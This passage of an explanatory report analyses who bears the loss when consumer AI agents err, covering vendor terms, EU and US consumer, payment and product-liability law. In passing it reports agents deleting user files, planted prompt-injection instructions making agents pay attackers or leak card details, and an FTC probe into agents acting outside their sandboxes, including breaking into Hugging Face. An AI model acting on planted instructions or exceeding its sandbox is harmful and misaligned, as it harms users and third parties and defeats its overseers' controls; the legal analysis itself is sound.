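Anthropic therefore has a good safety reason for a choice that also suits it commercially, and we cannot tell from the choice alone which reason mattered more. But prompt fatigue is a reason to show fewer prompts, not to give an agent permission to delete mail when it only needs to find a receipt. Codex's sandbox also avoids most prompts, and Anthropic could have turned on Claude Code's sandbox by default.

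## Can vendors' terms leave the risk with the user?

Vendors' terms can leave much of the risk with users, especially in the United States. OpenAI makes users responsible for what their dots do, for supervising them and for what they buy. It also caps its liability at the greater of $100 or a year's fees. Courts in the EU and UK can disregard terms that are unfair to consumers, while American courts usually reject only much harsher ones. A vendor's terms do not bind people who never agreed to them or excuse a vendor that misleads users about a default. But if an agent buys the wrong thing, the user's bank may refuse a refund because the user gave the agent access.

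### What users agree to

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, include a section on dots and similar features. Under these terms, users decide what access, authority and instructions to give a dot, and are "responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf." Users must also provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences," which includes setting limits and reviewing the dot's actions and messages. Users are responsible for transactions made on their behalf, and must monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to the bank or payment provider. OpenAI added the section between 11 September and 17 October, around the time it launched dots, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to online terms.

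OpenAI's terms have a separate section on connected apps, whose use is "at your own risk." OpenAI tells users in capital letters not to enable an app unless they know and trust the underlying service and have read its terms and privacy policy.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are shorter and broader. They make the user responsible for "all Actions," meaning anything Claude does on the user's behalf, such as processing data or operating software. Users also accept that these actions may not "operate as you intended" and agree not to rely on them without checking. The terms took effect on 8 October 2025, and ConductAtlas found the same version in force a year later. During that year, Anthropic made its automated reviewer the default in place of the user's approval, but the user remained responsible for Claude's actions.

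The social network X made a similar change on 9 October 2026. Its *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) makes users responsible for their use of X's services, including "features that perform autonomous actions on your behalf."

Google's clearest clause on agents is in its business terms for *Gemini Enterprise*, which make customers "solely responsible" for configuring agents, authorizing their access and supervising them, and "for all actions they perform." Consumers who used Gemini in April 2026 had only Google's general terms, dated May 2024, which made them responsible for their accounts. Google updated those terms on 30 July and told users in *Learn more about our updated Terms of Service* (2026) that the changes "won't affect the way you use our services."

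The Loyal Agents project compared the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok as of April 2026. All four put risk on users, and none of the companies expressly accepted a duty of loyalty, such as a lawyer or financial adviser may owe a client. Paying for a subscription made no material difference.

The table compares the main terms for users in the United States.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (May 2024 terms) | X and xAI |
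|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the user responsible for? | A dot's actions, supervision and transactions | "All Actions" | Activity on the account | X's autonomous features |
| What is the most the vendor would pay? | $100 or 12 months' fees | $100 or six months' fees | $200 or 12 months' fees | For Grok, $100 or the fees paid |
| Where do disputes go? | Arbitration, unless the user opts out in time | Courts in San Francisco | Courts in Santa Clara County, California | For X, courts in Texas, with arbitration as a fallback |

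In each case the greater of the two amounts applies.

### How much a vendor would pay

Someone who pays $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240 under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and $120 under Anthropic's terms. Those amounts would cover 8% and 4% of a $3,000 loss caused by an agent. A free user could recover at most $100 from either company.

These are maximum amounts, and the user would first have to show that the vendor was liable. OpenAI also excludes several kinds of loss, including lost data and lost profits. Anthropic excludes even direct damages, as far as the law allows. Google's cap does not apply to gross negligence or willful misconduct, according to the clause quoted by ConductAtlas.

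An indemnity is a promise by the user to cover the vendor's costs if someone else makes a claim. OpenAI requires one only from businesses and other organizations, as did Google's 2024 terms. Anthropic requires one from every American consumer, for claims related to the consumer's use of Claude or to Claude's actions.

Suppose Claude sends a private email thread to the wrong Priya, and a person described in the thread claims $5,000 from Anthropic. Anthropic's terms would let it ask the user for the $5,000 and its reasonable legal fees. If the user lost $5,000 through the same error, Anthropic would owe at most $100 or six months' fees.

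The person described in the thread could still sue Anthropic, because a contract does not take away the rights of someone who never agreed to it. The terms only affect whether Anthropic can pass the cost on to its user.

The word "responsible" in OpenAI's dots section is less definite than a cap or an indemnity. OpenAI does not specify whether it means that users must answer to other people for what the dot does, that they cannot claim against OpenAI, or that they break the contract if they supervise badly. In a dispute with a user, OpenAI would probably use the clause to argue that the user was at fault, and the cap to limit what it owes if that argument fails.

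### Different terms for Europeans

OpenAI and Anthropic offer European consumers better terms. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which also cover the UK and Switzerland, set no cap on what a consumer can recover. OpenAI promises "reasonable skill and care" and accepts responsibility for losses that result from its breach of the terms or that were reasonably foreseeable when the user agreed to them. Consumers can sue in their local courts under local law.

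The foreseeability rule could help the victim of a prompt injection attack. OpenAI warns in its help pages that its defenses do not eliminate the risk, so it would struggle to argue that the victim's loss was unforeseeable. But its service terms also apply in Europe, so OpenAI could reply that the user had accepted responsibility for what the dot did.

People who use ChatGPT for work get much less protection, because OpenAI's European terms bring back the $100 or 12-month liability cap and California law for business use. A freelance designer in Lyon who uses the same agent for client email and family shopping might have different rights depending on which task went wrong.

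Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for the European Economic Area and Switzerland keep the clause on "all Actions" and a liability cap of €100 or six months' fees. However, the cap does not apply where the law forbids one. These terms also do not require the user to indemnify Anthropic, and they let consumers sue in their home courts.

### How EU and UK law test a term

The EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993 covers terms that a business writes in advance and a consumer cannot negotiate. Such a term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and obligations, to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract remains in force if it can work without that term.

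The EU's Court of Justice explained how to apply the test in *Aziz*, a 2013 case about a Spanish mortgage. A court judges imbalance by comparing the consumer's position under the term with what national law would provide without it. It judges good faith by asking whether a business dealing fairly could reasonably assume that the consumer would have accepted the term in individual negotiations.

Businesses must also write their terms in plain language, and courts interpret an ambiguous term in the consumer's favor. A court normally cannot rewrite an unfair term in a milder form, so a vendor that claims too much protection may lose the whole clause.

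Clear terms that define the main subject of the contract are an exception. For example, a court will not decide whether a streaming service offers enough films for its price.

The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 uses nearly the same fairness test. It also requires a business to perform a service with reasonable care and skill, a duty the business cannot exclude. If digital content damages a consumer's device or other files, and reasonable care would have prevented the damage, the supplier must repair it or pay compensation. The supplier can limit this duty only with a term that passes the fairness test. The rule on damage seems well suited to an agent that deletes photographs, particularly one installed on the user's computer. It is less clear whether an agent on the vendor's servers counts as digital content or as a service.

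EU law has a comparable rule on quality. Under a 2019 directive, digital services must perform as consumers can reasonably expect, taking the company's advertising into account. A company can lower that standard only if the consumer separately and expressly accepts a specific difference, so a general "as is" clause is not enough. If a service falls short, the directive provides for repair, a lower price or cancellation. Whether the user can also claim for lost files depends on national law. Product liability claims are separate, and under EU law a contract cannot exclude them.

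### Would the supervision clause pass?

No court is known to have ruled on OpenAI's supervision clause, but under the European test, its validity appears to depend on how OpenAI uses it.

In the clause's favor, users know things OpenAI does not. If a user tells a dot to buy running shoes without giving a size and ignores the order confirmation, it seems fair to blame the user for at least part of the loss. The clause requires only oversight "appropriate to the task," so users don't have to check every calendar search. If people could negotiate the terms, most would probably still agree to give clear instructions and look at the results.

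But OpenAI controls much of what makes supervision possible. It decides which actions count as low-risk and need no approval. Users cannot view individual dot memories, and a dot may work overnight. A user who wakes to find that a dot has followed a planted instruction in an email can review what it did but can no longer prevent it. OpenAI could not reasonably assume that a consumer would agree in a negotiation to bear any resulting loss alone.

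Comparing the clause with national law leads to a similar result. Without the clause, a court would normally ask whether OpenAI took reasonable care and might reduce the compensation if the user was careless. The clause creates little imbalance if it has the same effect, but a large one if it blocks the user's claim even when OpenAI was careless.

OpenAI could argue that supervision is part of the main subject of the contract, because it sells a supervised assistant. This argument has some force, but OpenAI introduced dots as "built to handle everything." It would be hard for the company to advertise a product as working independently and then defend the clause by saying that users bought something they had to watch.

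A court in the EU or UK would therefore most likely let OpenAI rely on the clause when the user was careless, but not when OpenAI was. If the court found that the clause could only mean that the user bears every loss, it would probably disregard the whole clause.

### The *Terms of (Ab)Use* study

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), from Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab, is the most detailed study of AI services under these rules. It examines the terms for Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT from the position of a consumer in the EU, using a list of 59 questions and 21 documents saved on 6 November 2025. Two people read each service's terms separately, and a colleague with experience of legal terms settled their disagreements.

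All six services made users liable for their inputs and the AI's output. None accepted liability for the output or explained how users could control it. None promised any level of quality, and all could change the service without notice. DeepSeek's terms applied only Chinese law, and Pandit and colleagues call this unfair under the directive. They call several practices common to all the services only "potentially unfair," leaving the decision to regulators and courts.

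Even the two trained readers had difficulty with the documents. They initially differed on 86 answers, about a quarter of the total, and in 57 of those cases only one of them had recorded the information. ChatGPT has seven documents and Le Chat has one, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Terms of (Ab)Use* findings page. If trained readers with a checklist miss relevant terms, an ordinary user is unlikely to find a duty to supervise the agent in a separate document.

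The study is limited as evidence about agents because it predates dots and covered inputs and outputs, not actions such as deleting files. It also recorded most answers as yes or no, which can hide important differences. For example, OpenAI accepts responsibility for foreseeable loss in its European terms, while DeepSeek's disclaimer did not mention that the law might limit its effect.

### Why American courts are more likely to enforce the terms

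American courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract term. Under California law, which governs the American consumer terms of both OpenAI and Anthropic, a term must be both procedurally and substantively unconscionable. Procedural unconscionability concerns how the parties made the contract, such as whether one side had no real choice or the term came as a surprise. Substantive unconscionability concerns whether the term is unreasonably harsh or one-sided. A strong showing of one can make up for a weaker showing of the other.

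A user could easily show some procedural unconscionability, because OpenAI does not negotiate with subscribers and the supervision clause is in a second document that many will never open. It would be harder to show that the clause itself is harsh enough to be unconscionable. Telling people to supervise an agent in proportion to the risk is an ordinary precaution, so an American court would probably enforce the clause.

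Anthropic's indemnity is more vulnerable to legal challenge. It makes a consumer cover unlimited claims that may result from a fault in Claude, while Anthropic limits its own liability to as little as $100. A court could find that too one-sided to enforce.

California also refuses to enforce some limits on liability, even if they are not unconscionable. A company generally cannot use a contract to escape liability for fraud, willful injury or gross negligence. In 2025, the state's supreme court confirmed that the rule on willful injury also covers clauses that only limit damages. A vendor that knew a default was destroying files and kept it without warning anyone might lose its cap on damages. The cap would probably still apply to an ordinary programming mistake.

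Many disputes with OpenAI would never reach a court, because its terms require arbitration, a private process in which an arbitrator decides the case, unless users opt out within 30 days of creating an account. Those who don't opt out must first try to settle the matter informally for up to 60 days, although they can take an individual claim straight to a small claims court. They also give up the right to join a class action. If 25 or more people with the same or similar lawyers bring similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration company handles them in batches of up to 50.

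Class actions matter when a loss is large in total but too small for most users to pursue alone. If an agent's default costs each of 50,000 users $80, the total loss is $4 million, but no single user has much reason to sue. Under the US Supreme Court's 2011 decision in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion*, states cannot refuse to enforce an arbitration clause simply because it rules out class actions. Anthropic's consumer terms have neither an arbitration clause nor a class action waiver. X's terms have a class action waiver, and its fallback arbitration would take place before a retired federal judge in Tarrant County, Texas, according to ConductAtlas.

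### Defaults that mislead users

A vendor's terms do not stop a regulator from acting. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and the FTC applies a separate test for each.

A practice is deceptive if a company's statement, omission or conduct is likely to mislead people who are acting reasonably, and if the point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money. It considers the overall impression, so an accurate sentence in the terms may not correct a misleading set-up screen.

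Suppose a set-up screen offers to "help you reply to emails" and has a button to connect Gmail. It doesn't mention that the agent will search the whole mailbox whenever it considers that relevant, or that it may make low-risk changes without asking. The offer of help is true, so an FTC case would depend on the omissions. A reasonable user might expect the agent to open only the emails they ask about, and many would care about the difference. The vendor would argue that Google's consent screen corrects any false impression because it describes access to the mailbox. But the screen doesn't explain when the agent will ask for approval, so the omission about low-risk changes would be the stronger part of the FTC's case.

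A control that does not work as labeled would be easier to challenge. Michael and Roesner found two examples: Claude's "Needs approval" setting and Claude Cowork's warning about folder access. Both were statements to users about how a control worked, and the FTC normally presumes that express claims are material. The email drafts that Claude created without asking did little harm, which might make the FTC less interested in a case, but harm is not part of the deception test.

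### Could the user have changed the setting?

Under the unfairness test, a practice is unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A small loss to each of many people can count as substantial injury.

A vendor can reply that users could have avoided the injury by choosing "Always ask." The reply is strong if the set-up screen clearly explained the default and offered the alternative beside it. It is even stronger against someone who turned on Claude Code's bypass mode, because the vendor uses a dialog to ask that person to accept responsibility for unchecked actions.

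A vendor's case for leaving the risk with the user is much weaker if the user had no reason to look for the setting that makes the agent ask before changing anything. American courts consider whether consumers had reason to expect the harm and a practical way to prevent it. Someone who believes the agent already asks will not search the menus for that setting.

When Apple's customers entered a password to approve a purchase in a children's game, they also opened a 15-minute window in which a child could buy more without it. This window was a default permission much like an agent's, since one approval silently covered later actions. The FTC alleged that Apple had not told parents about the window, and in 2014 Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million. Amazon fought a similar case and lost in 2016, when a federal court in Seattle rejected its argument that customers could reasonably have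 avoided the charges.

Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command, so a vendor cannot assume that an approval prompt gave users a practical way to avoid harm. A court might still hold an individual user to their approval of a clear prompt, such as "Permanently delete 4,000 photos?"

Third parties are in a better position than users to answer the vendor's argument that users could have changed their settings. A person whose medical news is in a user's mailbox has no settings to change, so the argument does not apply to them.

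The last part of the test weighs harms against benefits. Broad access has a benefit when it makes an agent more useful, as does showing fewer prompts, but access that no feature uses benefits nobody. Zhu and colleagues found such unused access in ChatGPT's Gmail connector in December 2025. The FTC would still have to show that it had caused, or was likely to cause, substantial injury.

A successful FTC case under Section 5 might not compensate users, because a 2021 Supreme Court decision left the agency with fewer ways to obtain refunds. The case would most likely lead to an order requiring the vendor to change the default or describe it properly. Users cannot sue under Section 5 themselves, though many state consumer laws allow similar claims.

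### Ferguson's position and the Rytr case

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson thinks existing consumer protection and product liability law should apply to agents before Congress considers anything new. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he criticized companies for describing agents as if they were people, which he sees as a way to avoid liability. He said that if "someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," nobody would ask what to do about the tool (quoted in Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*).

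This rules out "the AI did it" as an excuse, but it does not settle who should pay. With a consumer agent, the user tells the tool what to do and the vendor decides how it works. A vendor could use Ferguson's comparison to blame the user. Meta's David Singleton did something similar when he said that Muse had followed direct instructions in cases like Robb's. Ferguson's comparison helps users only when the agent did something they had not asked for.

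Ferguson has also argued for a narrow reading of the FTC's powers. In 2024, the agency acted against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews. Ferguson dissented, arguing that unfairness requires proof of substantial injury that people cannot avoid, and that the FTC should not punish a developer because others might misuse a tool with many purposes. By the end of 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC had canceled its order against Rytr.

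Ferguson's dissent would make it harder for the FTC to challenge a broad default on the sole ground that it might cause harm. But Rytr's case was about customers who might use the tool to deceive other people, whereas a default permission is the vendor's own choice and can injure its customers. If the FTC could show that a default had led to many deleted files or leaked messages, a case against the vendor would be consistent with the dissent.

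At the start of October, Zweifel-Keegan described a formal FTC investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The investigation reportedly concerns safety controls on agents, the handling of consumer data, and incidents in which agents acted outside their sandboxes. In one incident, inadequately sandboxed OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

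In mid-October, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). As of early December, no formal complaint was publicly known. The reported subjects of the investigation overlap with default permissions, but nothing indicates that the FTC is examining consent screens or approval settings in consumer products.

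### Who pays for a wrong purchase

When an agent spends money by mistake, payment law may matter more than the vendor's terms. In the United States and the EU, a customer's protection depends largely on whether the payment was authorized.

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E cover debit cards and bank transfers. A transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the customer starts it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit. If a thief uses a stolen debit card, the customer loses at most $50 if they report the theft within two business days of learning of it, and at most $500 if they report it later. Losses can be unlimited if the customer doesn't report unauthorized transfers within 60 days of the statement that shows them.

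These protections do not cover transfers made by someone the customer gave the card, code or other means of access. The official commentary on Regulation E gives the example of a relative or co-worker who spends more than the customer allowed. The customer is fully liable for those transfers until they tell the bank that this person no longer has permission.

A bank could treat an agent the same way. If the user connected a debit card and told the agent to spend up to $100 on groceries, and the agent spent $400, the bank could argue that the user had given the agent access and must pay. Regulation E refers to a "person," and software is not one, so a court might instead treat the agent as the user's own instrument. That would also make the payment look authorized.

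Liability is harder to determine when an attacker manipulates the agent. The commentary treats a transfer as unauthorized if a criminal obtained the means of access through fraud, so the user has a good claim if a planted instruction makes the agent reveal a card number and the attacker uses it. But if the instruction makes the agent send the payment, the attacker never had the card, and the bank can point out that the user gave it to the agent.

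Credit cards offer somewhat better protection. Under the Truth in Lending Act, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorized use and can dispute a charge for goods that the shop did not deliver as agreed. But use is authorized if the person using the card had "apparent authority," meaning that the cardholder's conduct made the use look approved. And if an agent orders the wrong size, the cardholder cannot dispute the charge on that ground, because the shop delivered what the agent ordered.

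The shop can usually hold the user to the purchase as well. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, recognizes contracts made by electronic agents even if no person reviewed the agents' actions. It lets people cancel some transactions made by mistake, but only if they made the mistake themselves while dealing with another party's automated system.

In the EU, the second Payment Services Directive treats a payment as authorized only if the payer agreed to it in the way arranged with the bank. The bank has to prove this, and a record that someone used the card is not necessarily enough. The bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. Customers may have to pay up to €50 of the loss, or all of it if they acted fraudulently or were grossly negligent with security details. A bank might argue that giving an agent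 a banking password is gross negligence, especially if the bank's terms forbid sharing passwords.

For many online payments, EU law also requires strong authentication, such as a fingerprint combined with the user's phone, and ties the approval to a specific amount and recipient. This makes it easier to tell what the user agreed to. For example, a user who approves a €40 payment to one shop has not authorized a €400 payment to another.

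European shoppers can also cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, though they may have to pay for the return. This right matters more for honest mistakes, but it excludes some things an agent might buy, such as custom-made goods or a hotel room for a particular date. The UK has similar rules on both payments and cancellation. American federal law gives no general right to return an online purchase.

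| What happened | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker steals card details from the agent and uses them | Unauthorized; the user's loss is small if reported quickly | Unauthorized; normally a refund, less up to €50 |
| The agent orders the wrong item within its budget | Probably authorized; the user depends on the shop's return policy | Probably authorized; the user can usually cancel within 14 days |
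| The agent spends more than the user allowed | The bank may treat it as authorized because the user gave the agent access | Unauthorized if the user did not consent to that payment |
| A planted instruction makes the agent pay an attacker | Unclear; the bank can argue that the user supplied the access | Depends on whether the user approved that amount and recipient |

Requiring approval for each purchase, as ChatGPT Wallet does with Face ID, gives the user a chance to stop a wrong one. But a user who approves a wrong purchase will find it hard to argue later that the payment was unauthorized. If the agent misdescribed the purchase, the user may have a better claim against the vendor than against the bank, subject to the vendor's cap on liability.

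## Can a broad default make an agent a defective product?

A broad default could make an agent a defective product, but many users who lose files or money because of it would still recover nothing under product liability law. In the United States, a claimant usually must show that a narrower default was workable and would have prevented the loss. A court might also treat deleted files as a purely financial loss, which product liability rarely covers. In the EU, a directive that applies from 9 December 2026 covers software and destroyed personal files, and vendors cannot use their terms to avoid it. But the directive excludes files used for work, leaked messages and wrong purchases. No publicly known court ruling has decided whether an agent's permissions made it defective.

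### Design defects and missing warnings

American product liability is mostly state law. A manufacturing defect is a fault in one copy of a product, while a design defect is a flaw in the plan for every copy. Every new user gets the same default permissions, so a claim about those permissions would normally allege a design defect.

Many courts draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law by the judges, lawyers and professors of the American Law Institute. Under its test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. A court weighs what the alternative would cost, how it would affect the product's usefulness and whether it would create new dangers. The claimant does not have to build a prototype of the alternative.

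In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, the state supreme court's 1978 decision in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* gives claimants two ways to prove a design defect. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or that its design caused the injury, in which case the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court later limited the first test to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. Users wouldn't expect a request to renumber pages to erase the document, but few have any expectations about sandboxes or scopes.

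Failure to warn is a separate claim. A maker can be liable for leaving out a reasonable warning about a foreseeable danger that isn't obvious to users. But a warning does not excuse a danger that the maker could reasonably have removed. For example, a warning sticker on a saw is not enough if the maker could have added a guard at modest cost.

### Is an agent a product?

American courts developed these rules for physical goods and do not apply them to services or to the ideas in a book. In 1991, a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by people who had relied on a mushroom guide and eaten poisonous mushrooms. An agent resembles a good because people install it or sign up for it like other mass-market software, a service because it runs partly on the vendor's servers, and a book because it produces text.

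The best-known ruling on an AI system is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a federal court in Florida issued in May 2025. The mother of a 14-year-old boy sued over his suicide, which followed months of conversations with a chatbot. The judge treated the chatbot app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, rather than the ideas it expressed. The ruling came early in the case and let the claims continue. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed it.

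In 2023, a federal court in California took a similar approach to social media apps. It examined them one feature at a time and let product liability claims go ahead over features such as weak parental controls. A default permission is more like a parental control than a message, because it determines what the software can do, regardless of what text the software produces. Both rulings therefore help anyone challenging a default, though neither concerned an agent's access to files or accounts.

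### Would a narrower default have saved the files?

Narrower defaults are workable in at least some cases. OpenAI could have narrowed the defaults for four of ChatGPT's connectors in December 2025 without removing any features, and Codex already starts in a sandbox. A claimant would have more difficulty if the task required the power that caused the damage, as editing a document requires the power to change it.

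The claimant must also show that the alternative would probably have prevented this particular loss. The choice of alternative matters a great deal here:

| Alternative the claimant proposes | Effect on a mistaken deletion | Strength of the claim that it would have prevented the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access, for a task that needs no changes | The provider refuses the deletion | Strong |
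| A sandbox limited to one folder | The operating system blocks deletions elsewhere but not inside the folder | Depends on where the files were |
| A protected copy made before the task | The user restores the files | Strong, except for work done since the copy |
| An automated reviewer | It blocked 89% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's test | Fairly strong |
| An approval prompt | People refused 13.6% of the same commands | Weak, unless this user or prompt was different |

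Evidence that people approve almost any permission prompt weakens a claim that the vendor should have shown more prompts. A court would still consider the individual case, since a clearly worded prompt might have stopped that particular user.

The user may be partly at fault, for example for making a vague request, turning on bypass mode or keeping no backup. In California, a court reduces the compensation by the user's share of the fault. If an agent caused a $3,000 loss and the user was 30% at fault, the vendor would owe $2,100. In many other states, a user who was more than half at fault would get nothing.

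### Deleted files and purely financial loss

American courts generally do not allow product liability claims for purely financial loss, known as economic loss. The claimant must have suffered an injury or damage to property other than the product itself. Courts leave other losses to contract law, on the theory that buyers and sellers can divide those risks between themselves. The rule would normally block a product liability claim over an agent that booked the wrong flight.

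Deleted files are harder to classify. They were valuable to the user and separate from the agent, but the disk still works, so a vendor could argue that nothing physical was damaged. Courts have disagreed on this question in insurance cases. In 2000, a federal court in Arizona decided that a company had suffered "physical damage" when a power cut wiped programming from its computers. In 2003, a federal appeals court held that computer data was not tangible property, and a California appeals court held that losing a database was not a physical loss.

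Those courts were interpreting the wording of insurance policies, so a judge in a product liability case could decide differently. The rule may still be the most serious obstacle for an American who loses photographs. If it blocks the claim, the user must rely mainly on contract law, where the vendor's terms may cap compensation at as little as $100.

### California's AB 316 and the federal AI LEAD Act

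California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A vendor therefore cannot defend itself by saying that the model deleted the folder on its own.

Under AB 316, the claimant still has to prove a defect or carelessness, and the vendor can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame someone else. The law also covers people who use AI, so if an agent sends a private email to a stranger and a person described in it sues the user, the user cannot argue in defense that the agent acted alone.

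The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would go further by classifying AI systems as products and creating a federal right to sue their developers. It includes claims for defective design and failure to warn, and its design test also depends on whether a reasonable alternative design was available. It would also restrict contract terms that waive users' rights or unreasonably limit liability. The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee. Unless Congress passes it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will expire, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it without Durbin, who is leaving the Senate.

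### What the EU directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It originally applied to products marketed after 9 December 2026, but a correction in May extended it to include products marketed on that day. The old rules still apply to earlier products.

Software counts as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or on the vendor's servers. The maker is liable for a defect even if it took reasonable care. A company that sells an agent under its own name counts as a maker. The supplier of a defective component, which could include the underlying model, can be liable alongside that company. If the maker is outside the EU, the victim may be able to claim from an importer or the maker's authorized representative. Free, open-source software developed outside any business is exempt, which may protect the volunteers behind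 an agent such as OpenClaw, but not a company that builds a commercial product on it.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including how the vendor presented the product, how people can be expected to use it and how it works with other products. An agent "built to handle everything," as OpenAI described dots, may create higher expectations than one sold as an experimental tool for programmers. Unlike the American *Restatement*, the directive does not require the claimant to prove a reasonable alternative design, though evidence of one would help.

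Under the European Union's explanatory notes, a maker that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the harm that behavior causes. This rules out much the same excuse based on autonomy as AB 316 does.

The directive covers only death or injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Purely financial losses and breaches of privacy do not qualify on their own. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) connects this gap with JPMorgan Chase's 13 October warning that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any resulting losses. Someone whose agent leaks a medical email would have to rely on data protection law instead.

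A vendor cannot limit or exclude this liability by contract, and national law cannot cap it. OpenAI's supervision clause and Anthropic's €100 cap therefore have no effect on a valid claim under the directive. But a court can reduce or refuse compensation if the user's own fault contributed to the damage. Failing to supervise a dot could count as fault, whatever the terms say.

If an attacker exploits a security flaw that makes an agent defective, the victim can claim the full amount from the vendor, because an outsider's act does not reduce what the vendor owes. This rule could help victims of prompt injection, but they would still have to show that the public was entitled to expect better protection.

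### When a court presumes a defect

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. That is difficult when the vendor holds the logs, as in most of the incidents of 2026. Under the directive, a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective if any of these conditions is met:

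- The vendor fails to disclose evidence that the court ordered it to provide.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent that kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal or foreseeable use.

The directive's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. An agent that deletes a folder when asked to count its files seems comparable, but one that deletes too much when asked to "clean up" does not, because the vendor can argue that the agent followed the request.

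If technical complexity makes the defect, the causal link or both excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume them once the claimant shows that they are likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works. The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance with a log showing that the user selected the folder and approved its deletion.

### Deleted photographs and deleted lecture notes

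Deleted files are a familiar risk, so Welingelichte Kringen's *Wist een software-update je foto's?* (2026) introduces the new rules to Dutch readers with the example of an app that empties a photo library. Professional use can completely change the result of such a case.

Suppose Lena, a university lecturer in Hamburg, asks an agent to remove duplicate files from her laptop. The agent first went on sale in January 2027. Its default permissions let it permanently delete any file on the disk, and it erases a folder of originals. Lena has no backup. She pays €600 to a data recovery company, which retrieves most of the files. A court finds the agent defective and decides that Lena was 25% at fault because she had ignored a clear reminder to make a backup.

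| | The folder held family photographs | The folder held her lecture notes |
|---|---|---|
| Is this kind of data covered? | Yes | No, because she used it for work |
| Recovery cost of €600 | €450, after the reduction for her fault | €0 |
| Files that stay lost | Any financial loss; sentimental value only if national law allows | €0, even if she spends weeks rewriting them |
| If a free backup had existed | Probably €0, because she could have restored the files at no cost | €0 |
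| Other routes | Contract or negligence claims under national law | The same, but they are her only routes |

The agent, the default and the mistake are the same in both versions. To avoid an excessive number of lawsuits, the EU excluded data used professionally, even if people also use it privately. A family photograph that Lena shows in her lectures could therefore lose its protection. A student's notes from the same lectures would probably still be protected, since studying is not normally a profession.

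Lena could not recover the cost of the notes on her laptop, but if the agent had ruined the laptop itself, she could claim for it even though she used it for work. The directive excludes physical property only if it is used *exclusively* for professional purposes.

Many of the people most exposed to agents work for themselves and keep personal and business files together. A freelance photographer whose agent deletes client pictures would be in the same position as Lena with her notes. The new rules would also have excluded William Baude's constitutional law notes if he had lost them in an EU country.

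### Which countries have enacted it

EU countries must write the directive into their own law by 9 December 2026. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Another 12 had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed the new law in October, and it takes effect on 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria had only a consultation draft five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a law that would start on 1 January 2027, over three weeks late (Riksdag, 2026, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*). The Swedish proposal treats the loss from destroyed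 data as purely financial but compensates it anyway, so it avoids the problem an American claimant would face.

The delays matter because a consumer generally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. Courts must interpret existing national law to fit the directive where they can, and a person who loses out because of a delay may have a claim against the government. But someone in Austria whose photographs disappear in mid-December may have a harder case than someone in Germany.

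The start date may also leave existing agents outside the new rules. OpenAI brought dots to the European Economic Area in early December, just before the new rules apply, so a court might use the old rules, which did not clearly cover software or compensate for destroyed data. But the law can treat a product as new if an update changes it substantially. If OpenAI later gave dots a much broader default, the directive might cover them, provided that the change raised the level of risk and OpenAI had not foreseen it in its original risk assessment.

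### The vendors' best defenses

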